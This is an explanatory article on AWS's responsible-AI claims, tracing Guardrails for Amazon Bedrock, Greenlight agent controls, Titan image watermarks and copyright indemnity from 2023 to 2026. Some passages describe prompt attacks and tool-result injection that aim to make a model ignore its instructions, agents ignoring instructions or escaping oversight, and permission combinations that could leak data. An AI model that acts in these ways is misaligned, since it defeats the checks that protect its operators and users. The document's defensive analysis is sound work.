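# Adam Selipsky's AWS keynote of November 2023: Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q and the claims about responsible AI

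## What Selipsky said about responsible AI on 28 November 2023

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud-computing business, which rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. On 28 November 2023 its chief executive, Adam Selipsky, gave the main keynote at re:Invent, the company's annual conference in Las Vegas. He welcomed 50,000 people in the city and more than 300,000 watching elsewhere, according to CRN's *AWS CEO’s 6 Boldest Re:Invent Remarks On New AI, Chips* (2023). Much of the speech was about generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. In a short passage on responsible AI he launched Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, which lets businesses set rules for what an AI application may accept and produce. Twenty minutes later he launched Amazon Q, an AI assistant for developers and office workers.

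Selipsky had worked at AWS from its earliest days. He left in 2016 to run the software company Tableau and returned in 2021 to succeed Andy Jassy (Techflie, 2021).

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that gives customers access to foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that others adapt or build on. A large language model is a foundation model that handles text. In late 2023 Bedrock offered models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and others alongside Amazon's own Titan family, and Selipsky said it had more than 10,000 customers, according to ITPro's live blog *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023). All such models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false or invented statements as fact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined Selipsky on stage and said that the latest version of its Claude model had cut hallucinations by nearly half.

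AWS lets selected or all customers try an unfinished product during a preview, then releases the finished product at general availability. ITPro noted that Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which lets a model carry out tasks across a company's systems, was generally available on the day of the speech. Guardrails was only in limited preview, according to the Reuters story in Dunya News, *Amazon looks to lure corporate customers with generative AI safety measures*. Most customers could therefore build agents on Bedrock before they could apply Guardrails to them.

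### The setting in 2023

Several large companies had restricted chatbots at work that year, fearing that staff would leak confidential material through them. Fortune (2023) reported that Samsung temporarily banned ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in May and that Apple restricted its use the same month. Italy had banned ChatGPT for a few weeks over personal data. By May, OpenAI had added a mode that did not permanently save chats, and Microsoft was reportedly preparing a private version for companies.

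On 21 July President Joe Biden announced voluntary AI commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A photograph with the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) shows Selipsky in the Roosevelt Room for the announcement. The companies agreed, among other things, to test the security of their systems before release, share information about risks and report publicly on what the systems could do, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* (2023). They also promised research into watermarks and similar ways of marking AI-made content. The White House document, which ANSI (2023) quoted, referred to working with other companies and standards bodies "as appropriate" towards a technical framework for distinguishing AI-made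 sound and pictures from those made by people.

Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November, the British government asked companies to describe their safety policies, including the conditions under which they would consider it unsafe to go on deploying a model. Amazon's reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named no such condition. It said that testers assess whether a Titan model makes harm by a malicious person more likely or more severe than internet access alone would. Amazon wrote that the Titan models added no safety risk by that measure. It called the measurement of advanced models' capabilities "an evolving science".

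The same reply shows that parts of the later announcement already existed. Amazon told the government that it ran automatic filters on both the prompts and the outputs of models in Bedrock, and that it could define denied topics for the filters to catch. It was "actively exploring" watermarks for images and sound. It described the preview of its Titan text models as a time to collect feedback from established customers before general release.

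On 17 November, eleven days before Selipsky's keynote, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, but until then the company, which made the best-known chatbot and the technology behind much of Microsoft's AI business, had looked close to collapse.

### The argument

According to the chapter times on AWS's page for the keynote video, Selipsky turned to responsible AI at 1:06:00, launched Guardrails at 1:07:40 and moved on to the next subject at 1:08:40. He spent under three minutes on responsible AI, including the launch, in a speech of about two and a quarter hours. The page has no transcript, and reporters recorded his words differently.

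Selipsky began by saying that the capabilities that make generative AI promising "also do increase the potential for misuse", according to InformationWeek's *Selipsky at AWS re:Invent on Securing Data in the GenAI World*. Rediff's *AWS CEO on Responsible AI* (2023), a story from the Indian news agency PTI, has the weaker "possibly increase". (PTI disclosed under the story that its reporter was in Las Vegas at AWS's invitation.) Constellation Research's live blog *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) gives the risk as "the potential to deceive". The live blog is garbled elsewhere, and it places a guest from the drug company Pfizer before this passage, while AWS's chapter list places her after it. "Misuse" is almost certainly right. "Possibly" looks like a mishearing of "also do", since Constellation's version has an "also" at the same point, though only the recording can settle that.

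Selipsky concluded from this premise that "unprecedented collaboration" was needed among technology companies, policymakers, community groups, scientists and academics. As evidence that AWS was taking part, he cited the White House commitments and his own attendance at British prime minister Rishi Sunak's summit, where the talks covered Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

He then said, according to Rediff's report, that one important part of responsible AI is to keep consumers' exchanges with an application safe, free of harmful output and inside the company's own guidelines. He added that the easiest way to do this is to limit what information models can or can't return. The reports differ here too. DT Next's *AWS announces guardrails around GenAI as Salesforce, Nvidia expand partnerships* (2023) has limits on what information models "can and can't do", which would cover a model's actions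 as well as its answers. However, "return" makes more sense with "information", also appears in Constellation's notes, and fits the product he went on to announce.

His examples were a bank that keeps its online assistant from giving investment advice, a shop that keeps its assistant from using hate speech and insults, and a utility that removes personal details from summaries of customer calls.

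None of these cases involves misuse in the sense Selipsky opened with, because nobody in them sets out to deceive or injure anyone with AI. The bank has a regulatory problem, the shop has a reputation to protect, and the utility has a duty of privacy to its callers. Reuters similarly described the offer as protection for corporate customers against "legal and reputational damage". Customers also set the rules themselves. In Reuters' paraphrase, Selipsky recommended the service as a way for customers to put the limits "they see fit" on their AI. A customer who wanted to produce disinformation would be unlikely to forbid it.

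AWS did have an answer to that customer, though it does not appear in press accounts of the speech. As Amazon had told the British government, its Responsible AI Policy prohibits customers from using its AI services for intentional deception, harassment or impersonation without consent, among other things. AWS may run automated checks for abuse and suspend a customer who persists. These measures address misuse much more directly than a bank's rule about investment advice, and they leave the judgement to AWS.

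Selipsky's decision to introduce Guardrails can fairly be defended, but that does not mean the easiest measure goes far towards solving the problem that was supposed to require unprecedented collaboration. He called safe exchanges only one component of responsible AI, and a provider with more than 10,000 customers could not write one set of rules to suit a bank, a shop and a drug company. Guardrails came on top of the protections already inside the models, as Analytics India Magazine noted in *AWS Subtly Calls Out OpenAI ChatGPT Security Flaws, Introduces Bedrock Guardrails*. A filter against abuse also protects the person at the other end, whatever the shop's motive for turning it on. However, the British government had warned in its own questionnaire that controls on prompts and similar safety features "can be bypassed by knowledgeable users", and so had asked companies about monitoring.

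Guardrails do even less to address the fears that Reuters reported alongside the launch. Unnamed safety advocates had warned that generative AI could escape its makers' control, produce increasingly dangerous content, or run entire systems without oversight, and they were particularly worried about persuasive material on social media. A rule on what a bank's assistant may discuss does not stop someone from writing persuasive posts with another company's model. Guardrails are slightly more relevant to systems that act alone because, according to CRN, Selipsky said that customers could apply them to agents too. But limiting what a model returns does not give a person the ability to see what a system is doing and stop it, and Selipsky's reported argument did not address that kind of oversight.

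It did not cover hallucination either. An assistant can avoid every forbidden subject and never insult anyone, yet still give a customer a wrong answer with complete confidence.

### The attack on rivals

Selipsky promoted AWS partly by criticizing its rivals, whom the coverage identified as OpenAI and Microsoft. Before he brought Amodei on stage, he told customers that they did not want a cloud provider "beholden primarily to one model", and Constellation Research reported that he alluded to "the events of the past 10 days". The advice carried some weight that week because any company that had built everything on OpenAI's models had just spent several days unsure of its supplier. Amazon also had a stake in the matter, since it had announced in September that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, as DT Next reported.

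While introducing Amazon Q, Selipsky said that other providers "have launched tools without data privacy and security capabilities" that virtually every enterprise requires, and that many chief information officers had banned the most popular chat systems. In his view, security works better when a company designs it in from the start than when it adds it later. He had already promised that when a customer adapts a model in Bedrock, AWS makes a private copy, keeps the customer's data off the public internet and does not use that data to improve the underlying model. He added that employees would not be able to use Q to see anything they lacked permission to see without it.

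He also showed a slide with a CNBC headline about Microsoft briefly restricting its employees' access to ChatGPT over security concerns, according to Analytics India Magazine. Microsoft's internal notice on 9 November did cite "security and data concerns". But the company restored access about an hour later and called the restriction an error, according to IAPP's summary of the reporting, *Microsoft temporarily blocked employee access to ChatGPT* (2023). Microsoft said it had "inadvertently" switched on a control system for all employees, according to Rowe (2023), in *Microsoft Accidentally Kept Employees From Using ChatGPT*. Amazon had itself blocked ChatGPT over similar worries, Gizmodo noted in *Microsoft Temporarily Blocked ChatGPT for Employees, Citing Security Concerns*.

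The bans were real, though "many" is vague. Constellation's analyst put the share at 22% of organisations in his latest survey of chief information officers. The charge fitted the ChatGPT of late 2022 better than the market of November 2023. By then OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for businesses, and had said repeatedly that it did not train models on data that customers sent through its programming interface. Only the use of Amazon Q could show whether designing in security from the start would serve AWS better, and Q was still a preview on the day of the speech.

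### Who announced what

Selipsky launched Guardrails and Amazon Q in his keynote, and both appear as launches in AWS's chapter list for the speech. He did not launch Titan Image Generator, although later accounts tend to run the week's announcements together. He told the audience that more Titan models would come in the next day's keynote, according to TechRadar's live blog *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023). In that keynote, on 29 November, Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice-president in charge of data and AI, launched the image generator and said that its pictures would carry an invisible watermark by default. AWS's chapter list for the keynote has the launch at 19:50.

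It is less clear whether Selipsky himself announced the indemnity, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims over the output of Amazon's models. Reuters attributed it to Amazon "at the conference" and added that the company gave no details. AWS's chapter list for his speech has no entry for it. The only source that attributes it to him is a newswire headline, Benzinga's *Live At AWS re:Invent, CEO Adam Selipsky Says It Will Indemnify Customers* (2023), stamped 5:01 pm with no time zone. If the stamp is in universal time, that was 9:01 am in Las Vegas, about an hour into the speech and within minutes of his remarks on the Titan models. ITPro reports that he said at that point that AWS chose its training data carefully, and a promise about copyright would fit naturally there. If the stamp is in US Eastern time, it falls hours after he had finished, but the word "live" in the headline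 makes that less likely. He probably did mention the indemnity on stage, in a sentence or so, and left the terms to others.

Amazon announced on 14 May 2024 that Selipsky was leaving AWS. Matt Garman, who had been the head of AWS's sales, marketing and global services, succeeded him on 3 June.

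## Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, from the 2023 preview to checks on AI agents in 2026

A guardrail checks the text that passes in both directions between a customer's application and the model. *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock helps implement safeguards customized to your use cases*, AWS's launch blog post, also uses Selipsky's example of the bank assistant. A developer at the bank creates a denied topic, names it "Investment advice" and describes it in a sentence of plain English. AWS's sample description covers questions, guidance and recommendations about managing or allocating money to earn a return or reach a financial goal.

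Suppose a customer of the bank asks whether to move her savings into shares. The application sends her question to Bedrock, where the guardrail compares it with the description. The question matches, so instead of an answer she gets a message that the bank wrote in advance. If she asks only what kinds of account the bank offers, the question passes and the model writes a reply. The guardrail then checks the reply before she sees it, because a model can give advice she didn't ask for. A plain list of accounts goes through, but if the model adds that one of them is the best way to grow her money, the guardrail blocks the reply.

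Because the comparison is based on meaning, it can block acceptable requests or allow prohibited ones. For example, no bank would want to block a customer's request to set up a monthly transfer into a savings account, but the request fits a literal reading of AWS's description because she is allocating money to reach a financial goal.

### What existed on 28 November 2023

In the preview, customers could define denied topics and set the strictness of content filters for hate, insults, sexual content and violence. Both checks worked with every large language model in Bedrock, including models that customers had adapted. Customers had to ask their AWS support contacts for access.

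AWS said that masking of personal data was still "in the works", and CIO Dive also reported it as a feature to come. In its press release, Amazon promised masking for early 2024, along with a profanity filter and lists of custom words to block. The preview could therefore handle the bank and the shop in Selipsky's speech, but not his third example, the utility, which needed masking.

### The release of April 2024

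AWS made Guardrails generally available in April 2024, at first in two US regions. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters* lists two more content filters, a misconduct filter for criminal activity and a prompt-attack filter for attempts to make a model ignore its developer's instructions or its safety training. AWS also added the word filters it had promised, with a ready-made list of profanities and room for up to 10,000 custom phrases of at most three words each. In its demonstration, AWS blocked a question about a rival firm by adding the rival's name to the word filter.

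The release also added masking, which AWS demonstrated with a call-centre transcript. A caller cancels a hotel booking and gives her name, email address and booking number, 550e8408. The developer has set the guardrail to detect names and email addresses, which are built-in types of personal data. For the booking number, the developer writes a pattern that matches eight characters in a row, each a digit or a letter from A to F. The model, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2, follows a prompt to summarise the call and put all three details at the top, and the guardrail masks them before the summary reaches the application.

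Unlike the check for a denied topic, the pattern in that example matches characters without regard to meaning, so it fits a date written as 20240423 as well as a booking number. The masking also happened only after the model had received the caller's details. Until April 2025, customers could mask personal data only in a model's answers. For prompts, their only option was to block the whole request, which would have made the call summary impossible. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* announced masking for prompts as well, so that the model receives a tag such as NAME-1 instead of the name.

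At first, developers could choose whether to use Guardrails for each request they sent to a model. The April 2025 update let a company's security team make a particular guardrail compulsory, and Bedrock now rejects any request covered by that rule if it doesn't use the guardrail. That probably matters more to a large company than another filter would, because the company no longer has to rely on each team of developers remembering to turn the guardrail on.

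### The 85% and 88% figures

AWS wrote at the April 2024 release that Guardrails blocked "as much as 85% more harmful content" than the protection built into some models on Bedrock. The figure is relative to what the model already blocks, so if a model alone blocks 40 of 100 harmful items, an 85% increase brings the total to 74, and 26 still get through. Ghoshal's trade press report on the release changed the claim to blocking "up to 85% of harmful content", which would let only 15 of the 100 items through.

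AWS's 85% figure must come from a model that missed at least 46 of every 100 test items on its own. A model that already blocked 55 could not improve by 85%, because that would take it past 100. "As much as" means that this was the best result, and "some" suggests that other models gained less.

The post does not name the models, describe the test items or specify how strict the filters were. It also doesn't report how much harmless content they blocked, which makes the 85% hard to interpret, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every harmful item. A second layer of filtering plausibly helps a weakly protected model, but the figure is almost no use to a company deciding how strictly to set its own filters.

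In April 2025 AWS released content filters for images and said that Guardrails detected harmful images and text with "up to 88% accuracy". Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right, so it depends heavily on how many of the items are harmful. If 50 of 1,000 images were harmful, a filter that blocked nothing would be 95% accurate. A filter that was right about 88% of each kind would catch 44 of the 50 harmful images but also block 114 of the 950 harmless ones, so most of the images it blocked would be harmless.

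The announcement again does not describe the test. In its demonstration, the misconduct filter at its highest setting blocked a diagram about bypassing network security and a written request for the same thing. These two successes do not show how often the filter fails.

At each level of strictness, a customer needs to know what share of harmful items the filter catches and what share of harmless items it blocks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) announced a way to measure both. In detect mode, a guardrail reports what its rules would have done without applying them. A bank could run a month of real questions through it, have staff label a sample, and count both kinds of mistake before using the filter with customers. The results would apply only to that bank's questions, which are the ones it needs to check.

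### Checks for false answers

AWS added its first check for hallucinations, the contextual grounding check, in July 2024. As Tech Brew's *Amazon's new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024) explained, the check compares a model's answer with a reference text that the application supplies, and the customer sets two thresholds. The first is how confident the check must be that the answer is based on the reference text and adds nothing to it. The second is how relevant the answer must be to the question.

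If the bank's price list says that an unarranged overdraft costs £15, an answer that says £50 should fail on support. An answer that correctly gives the mortgage fee should pass on support but fail on relevance, because the customer asked about overdrafts. The support check measures agreement with a document, so an answer with last year's fee passes if the bank forgot to replace last year's price list.

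AWS said at the launch that the check filtered out over 75% of hallucinated answers, both in summaries and in answers drawn from a company's own documents. If that figure is right, up to one in four hallucinated answers still gets through. Results also depend on the thresholds the customer sets. Higher thresholds block more false answers but also more true ones, particularly those the model has worded very differently from the source.

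In the same month, AWS opened Guardrails to models outside Bedrock. VentureBeat's *AWS makes guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock* reported that customers could connect any model or application to the checks, even if they did not use Bedrock.

Automated Reasoning checks, which AWS previewed in December 2024 and released in August 2025, test an answer against rules written in formal logic. The customer supplies a policy document, and the service turns it into rules that the customer can inspect and correct. For example, a policy might grant parental leave to full-time staff after 12 months of employment. If an employee says that she works full time and joined eight months ago, and the assistant tells her that she qualifies, the service translates the exchange into the same logical terms. She meets the full-time condition but not the 12-month one, so the answer contradicts the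 rule, and the check can identify which condition failed.

AWS promises "prevention of factual errors from hallucinations" by mathematical verification, in a definition that HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* reproduces. That promise is too broad, because the check can verify only claims that the rules cover. It can't verify an answer about the company's history, or about a policy that nobody has turned into rules. If the rules misstate a policy, the check will approve answers that repeat the mistake.

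AWS said the checks were up to 99% accurate. A logical deduction is either valid or not, so the errors presumably arise when a language model translates ordinary language into logic. That risk is small for the parental-leave question, but it grows when policies use words like "reasonable" or "where appropriate", which have no exact counterpart in a rule.

### From answers to actions

Checking the user's question and the final answer suits a chatbot, but an agent does much of its work between the two. It plans, calls a software tool, reads the result and plans again, often for dozens of steps per request. Guardrails covered Bedrock's agents from the first preview, but AWS built most of its checks for these steps later.

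In November 2025, AWS extended the existing filters to computer code, so they could look for malicious instructions or personal data inside a program (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases*, 2025). In June 2026, it added InvokeGuardrailChecks, a programming interface that lets developers run a single check at any step of an agent's work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), the interface returns severity and confidence scores and leaves the developer's application to block, allow, retry or log the step.

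An option other than blocking is useful because mistakes add up over a long task. A filter that wrongly stops one harmless step in 100 would hardly bother a chatbot's users, but an agent doing a 50-step task would have about a 40% chance of at least one false stop, which could make the agent useless.

The June interface still relied on developers to call the checks. The same month, AWS offered a stricter arrangement through AgentCore, its service for running agents. Agents' tool calls pass through the AgentCore gateway. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes using guardrail results at that gateway, outside the agent's own code, so the check applies even if an agent ignores its instructions.

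These checks mostly assessed each message or tool call by itself. On 29 November 2026 AWS announced two checks that also use earlier parts of a session, according to *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) on the news-summary site AiSeek. The application sends the developer's standing instructions and the earlier exchanges, and the service selects the parts relevant to the current step.

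One of the two checks looks for prompt attacks. The history should help it to recognise an attack that someone has spread over several messages or hidden in the result of a tool. It should also cut false alarms. Telling a coding agent to ignore generated files is an ordinary request during a programming session, but out of context it can look like an attempt to override the agent's instructions. The other check examines prompts and tool calls for security threats, such as a connection to an address that AWS knows to be malicious or a command that could expose passwords. The application can then stop the call, record it or ask the user to confirm it. AWS gave access only to selected customers, in two US regions, and AiSeek found no performance figures in the announcement.

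### Garman's case for engineering, and AWS Greenlight

Six days before that announcement, when the industry was worried about agents that had escaped their makers' control, Selipsky's successor Matt Garman published a 1,300-word blog post on AI safety. *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches* (Bensinger, 2026) summarized the post as a case for better engineering over a kill switch. Garman wrote that promises about intentions do not build trust, and that companies should engineer systems so that "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* (Hindustan Times, 2026) listed his remedies as stronger engineering, tighter permissions and continuous testing. He also urged companies to be bold in deploying AI (Moore, 2026, *'Get the foundation right'*).

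Garman has a good point about timing. An agent can move money or delete records long before a person notices, and by then an off switch is little help. But permissions restrict only what somebody thought to restrict, and being able to halt an agent is most useful when it does something nobody foresaw. A company can use both permissions and an off switch. AWS also rents out the computing power that its customers' agents run on, so it gains from bold deployment whether or not Garman's advice is sound.

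On 1 December Garman announced AWS Greenlight in his keynote at re:Invent. *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him calling it "probably one of the biggest technology launches of the last year". He argued that it was needed because an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%, according to *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is nearly 37%.) This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the job. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better, though it could not undo some of them, such as a payment to the wrong account.

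Greenlight applies automated reasoning to an agent's actions. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, gives the fullest account of the steps:

- Greenlight starts by denying the agent every tool and network destination, and the company decides which to allow.
- A language model drafts rules from materials that the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. One such rule might be never to move money without approval.
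- Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for routes by which the agent could reach something outside its permitted access.
- The company sees which past calls a proposed rule would have blocked, then approves or rejects it.
- The AgentCore gateway, or an open-source container for agents called Strands Box, applies the approved rules to every tool call. The agent cannot change them.

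Frank Dickson of Dickson Research told CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that enforcing rules outside the agent was not new, since AgentCore already did it and Microsoft had released an open-source toolkit for it in April. He saw the advance in the analysis Greenlight does before a rule takes effect. Greenlight searches the possible orders in which an agent could call its tools for any that would break a rule, so it can find permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send email outside the company could leak the records. A tester would find that route only by thinking to try it.

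In its press release, which PR Newswire carried in Chinese as *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, AWS promises that agents will always stay within their set limits. Dickson's account of AWS's technical documentation describes a more limited guarantee, in which the proof assumes that each tool did what it reported. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the agent goes ahead without breaking any rule. Greenlight cannot determine who counts as a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact. Its analysis of permissions covers the gateway that the customer names but does not establish that the agent has no other way out. Greenlight also cannot reach a verdict on some questions.

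Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Info-Tech, asked in the same article what happens when an agent tries something nobody wrote a rule for. Denial by default covers part of this, since an agent can't use a tool that nobody approved. It is less clear what happens when an agent uses an approved tool in an unexpected way, the case Garman's critics would care about most. Bellamkonda also noted that AWS had published no terms for moving a company's rules to another supplier.

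Greenlight was still in preview in early December 2026, with no price, list of regions or release date. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics planned to use it. LoanLogics wanted to check its agents against thousands of lending policies and record the reason for each decision.

Writing the rules may prove harder than enforcing them. Bellamkonda observed that a finance department can set a ceiling on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with an upset customer. Dickson said most companies' policies are in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees or in exceptions nobody wrote down. He thinks mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. The bank in AWS's first example had an easier job because it had to describe only one subject to avoid. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent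 Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told the consultancies and resellers at the conference that customers "need your help" to put the new tools into practice.

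## Image watermarks and copyright cover, from 2023 to 2026

AWS launched Titan Image Generator in November 2023 with an indemnity against copyright claims and an invisible watermark that software can detect. The watermark resulted from Amazon's commitments to the White House.

### A signal in the pixels and a label in the file

A digital picture is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels, which a computer stores as numbers. An invisible watermark typically changes many of those numbers by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that software can detect. Because the pattern is part of the picture, a screenshot copies it. The other common method is to put a label in the file's metadata, where a camera stores the date and exposure. A label can hold much more information, but a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites strip metadata from the pictures people upload.

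AWS added a label to Titan images, alongside the existing watermark, on 20 September 2024, according to its *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). The label follows an open specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, and records the model, the platform and the type of task. The type of task is useful because customers also edit photographs with Titan. If a shop uploads a photograph of a handbag and has Titan replace the background, the watermark shows only that the file came from Titan, but the label should also show that Titan edited an existing picture.

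In its 2023 press release, Amazon called the watermarks "designed to be resistant to alterations". Vasi Philomin, the AWS vice-president for generative AI, told The Verge that AWS had wanted a mark that would leave the picture's appearance alone, cause no delay and resist being "cropped or compressed out". Gizmodo's *Amazon’s New AI Image Generator Creates an ‘Invisible Watermark’ on Every Deepfake* reported that the finished watermark did resist cropping and compression, though Philomin may have been describing only a goal. Neither he nor the press release specified how much of either the watermark could survive.

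### What the detector can establish

For nearly five months, customers could not check for the watermark themselves. An Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that AWS could check a picture's origin during the preview and would later share tools with "any organization". AWS (2024) announced a watermark detector on 23 April 2024. Customers could upload a picture in the Bedrock console, the website where they manage the service, or send it through a programming interface that was still in preview. Both options required an AWS account.

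In *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, Antje Barth of AWS tried the detector on two pictures. The first was a green iguana she had made with Titan for the November preview announcement, *Amazon Titan Image Generator, Multimodal Embeddings, and Text models are now available*. The detector returned GENERATED with HIGH confidence. The second was a meerkat facing the sunset, which she had made with Stable Diffusion XL, another company's model on Bedrock. The detector returned NOT_GENERATED, and Barth correctly concluded that Titan most likely hadn't made the picture.

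However, the name NOT_GENERATED is misleading, because an AI model did generate the meerkat. The detector looks only for Amazon's own watermark, so it returns the same result for a genuine photograph, a picture from another company's model and a Titan picture whose watermark has become unreadable. If a newspaper received 200 AI-made pictures and only six came from Titan, even a perfect detector would return NOT_GENERATED for the other 194, and an editor who took that to mean "real" would publish them.

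An editor can learn more from a positive result, but the iguana was an easy test because Barth was checking her own picture and reported no edits to it. She warned in the same post that confidence may be low if somebody has modified the picture. AWS's user guide, *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, also warns of less accurate results for modified images. Social networks routinely resize and compress uploaded pictures, so this warning applies to many of the pictures a newspaper would most want to check. The warning is compatible with "resistant to alterations", since a resistant mark can still weaken, but it is much harder to reconcile with a mark that nobody can remove by cropping or compressing the picture.

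AWS could have settled the matter with test results. Its service card *Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025) describes the model's intended uses, limits and testing. In it, AWS reports that the model blocked 90% of the harmful prompts in one test set, and that version 2 accepted 91.6% of the harmless prompts in another, up from 86.5%. But the passage on watermarks has no figures. A newspaper would have to run its own tests to learn how often the detector still finds the mark after ordinary edits, such as halving a picture's width, and how often it reports a mark in a picture that has none.

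HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found a weakness in the watermark and reported that AWS had fixed it by 13 September 2024.

In its Service Terms, AWS also prohibits customers and their users from removing, obscuring or altering the watermarks and metadata that identify a Bedrock model's output as AI-made. These terms bind the customer that generated an image, but not an outsider who copies it from the customer's website.

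### Old pictures after the models close

AWS scheduled Titan Image Generator v2 to close on 30 June 2026 and its successor, Nova Canvas, on 30 September, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. After a model's closing date, requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. Pictures made with the models stay in circulation, and people may still want to check them years later.

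After Titan's closing date, the user guide still had instructions for checking pictures from both models, so customers could probably still check old Titan pictures, though it's less clear for how long. More than two years after the detector's release, AWS still described it as a preview and warned that the programming interface could change. To use the interface, developers had to uninstall the current version of AWS's programming kit and install a special one. In 2024 AWS had called detection in the console generally available, but the later guide describes that as a preview too.

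The C2PA label is less dependent on AWS, because anyone can read it on a public website, Content Credentials Verify. But AWS began adding labels only in September 2024, and the website can't read a label if somebody has removed the metadata. Titan pictures from the first ten months have only the watermark, and only AWS offers a detector for it.

### The copyright promise

By late 2023, artists had sued several makers of image generators for training on their work without permission, and customers worried that they might be sued too. ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* reports that nearly a third of the Fortune 500 companies in a survey by Acrolinx named intellectual property as their biggest concern about generative AI. Customers couldn't easily judge the risk because Amazon had not disclosed what pictures it trained Titan on. Even in the later service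 card, AWS describes the data only as a mix of licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available material. An indemnity is a sensible answer because it puts the risk on the company that knows what the data contains.

Amazon's written promise in November 2023 was a single sentence in the press release. It covered claims that "generally available Amazon Titan models or their outputs" infringed copyright.

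In section 50.10 of its Service Terms, as of May 2026, AWS promises to defend customers against claims that a covered service's output infringes someone's intellectual property, and to pay any final judgment or settlement. The agreement's cap on damages does not apply. Unlike the 2023 sentence, the terms cover other intellectual property as well as copyright, though not trademarks.

Section 50.10 covers only output. In the service card, AWS points customers to its standard indemnity for claims about the models and their training data. It calls only the output cover "uncapped".

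Four imaginary customers show where the promise applied.

If a travel company writes hotel descriptions with Titan Text Express and a guidebook publisher claims that one description copies its text, the company is covered under both the 2023 and 2026 wordings, as long as it meets the conditions. Titan Text Express was generally available in November 2023 and is on the 2026 list of covered services.

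Amazon's written promise would not have covered an advertising agency that tried Titan Image Generator in December 2023, because the model was still in preview and the promise applied only to generally available models. But Swami Sivasubramanian, who launched the model, had told the conference that Amazon would protect customers accused of infringement over its images, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by ETCentric. He may have meant the finished product. A careful lawyer would have relied on the written promise and told the agency to keep preview images out of paid campaigns. The promise covered the model once it became generally available in April 2024.

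If a software company builds a product on Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, the 2023 promise doesn't apply, because Claude isn't a Titan model. The 2026 terms class other companies' models as third-party content, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that the sellers' own terms may apply. The company must therefore look to Anthropic for any cover. Amazon did promise to cover applications it made itself, even when they run on another company's model, according to Best of AI's *Amazon joins AI image creation fray with new model*, a summary of The Verge's report.

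A toy maker might tune Titan Image Generator on pictures of its products. The 2023 sentence does not mention tuned models. Under the 2026 terms, the toy maker loses its copyright cover only if the infringement would not have happened without the tuning. If its training pictures included a rival's doll and the model reproduces it, the toy maker pays. If the model copies an unrelated landscape photograph, the tuning probably made no difference and AWS should pay. The toy maker could test this by running the same prompt through the untuned model, but only until AWS shuts that model down.

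### How a customer can lose the cover

Tuning is one of seven exclusions. AWS also owes nothing if:

- the customer's own prompt or data infringes somebody's rights;
- the customer interferes with the available filters and tools, fails to turn them on or ignores AWS's instructions;
- the customer's use of the service breaches its agreement with AWS;
- the claim arises after the customer has received notice to stop using the output;
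- the customer knew, or should have known, that the output might infringe;
- the claim is about a trademark.

The last two exclusions matter most for pictures of famous characters. AWS designed Titan to refuse requests for them, and one example in the service card is a request for a boy playing with Simba, the lion in Disney's film. If Titan produced a recognisable Simba anyway, a customer who printed him on T-shirts would struggle to claim ignorance. The cover is much more useful when a picture closely resembles the work of an obscure photographer, because the customer has little chance of spotting the copying. The exclusions are therefore reasonable.

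The exclusion for filters is harder to apply. Customers can't turn off Titan Image Generator's built-in safety filters, so they can't easily trigger the exclusion by neglect. But customers who use Titan's text models choose whether to add Guardrails, and section 50.10 doesn't specify whether an unused guardrail counts as a filter they failed to turn on. A company that wants to rely on the indemnity should ask AWS about this in writing.

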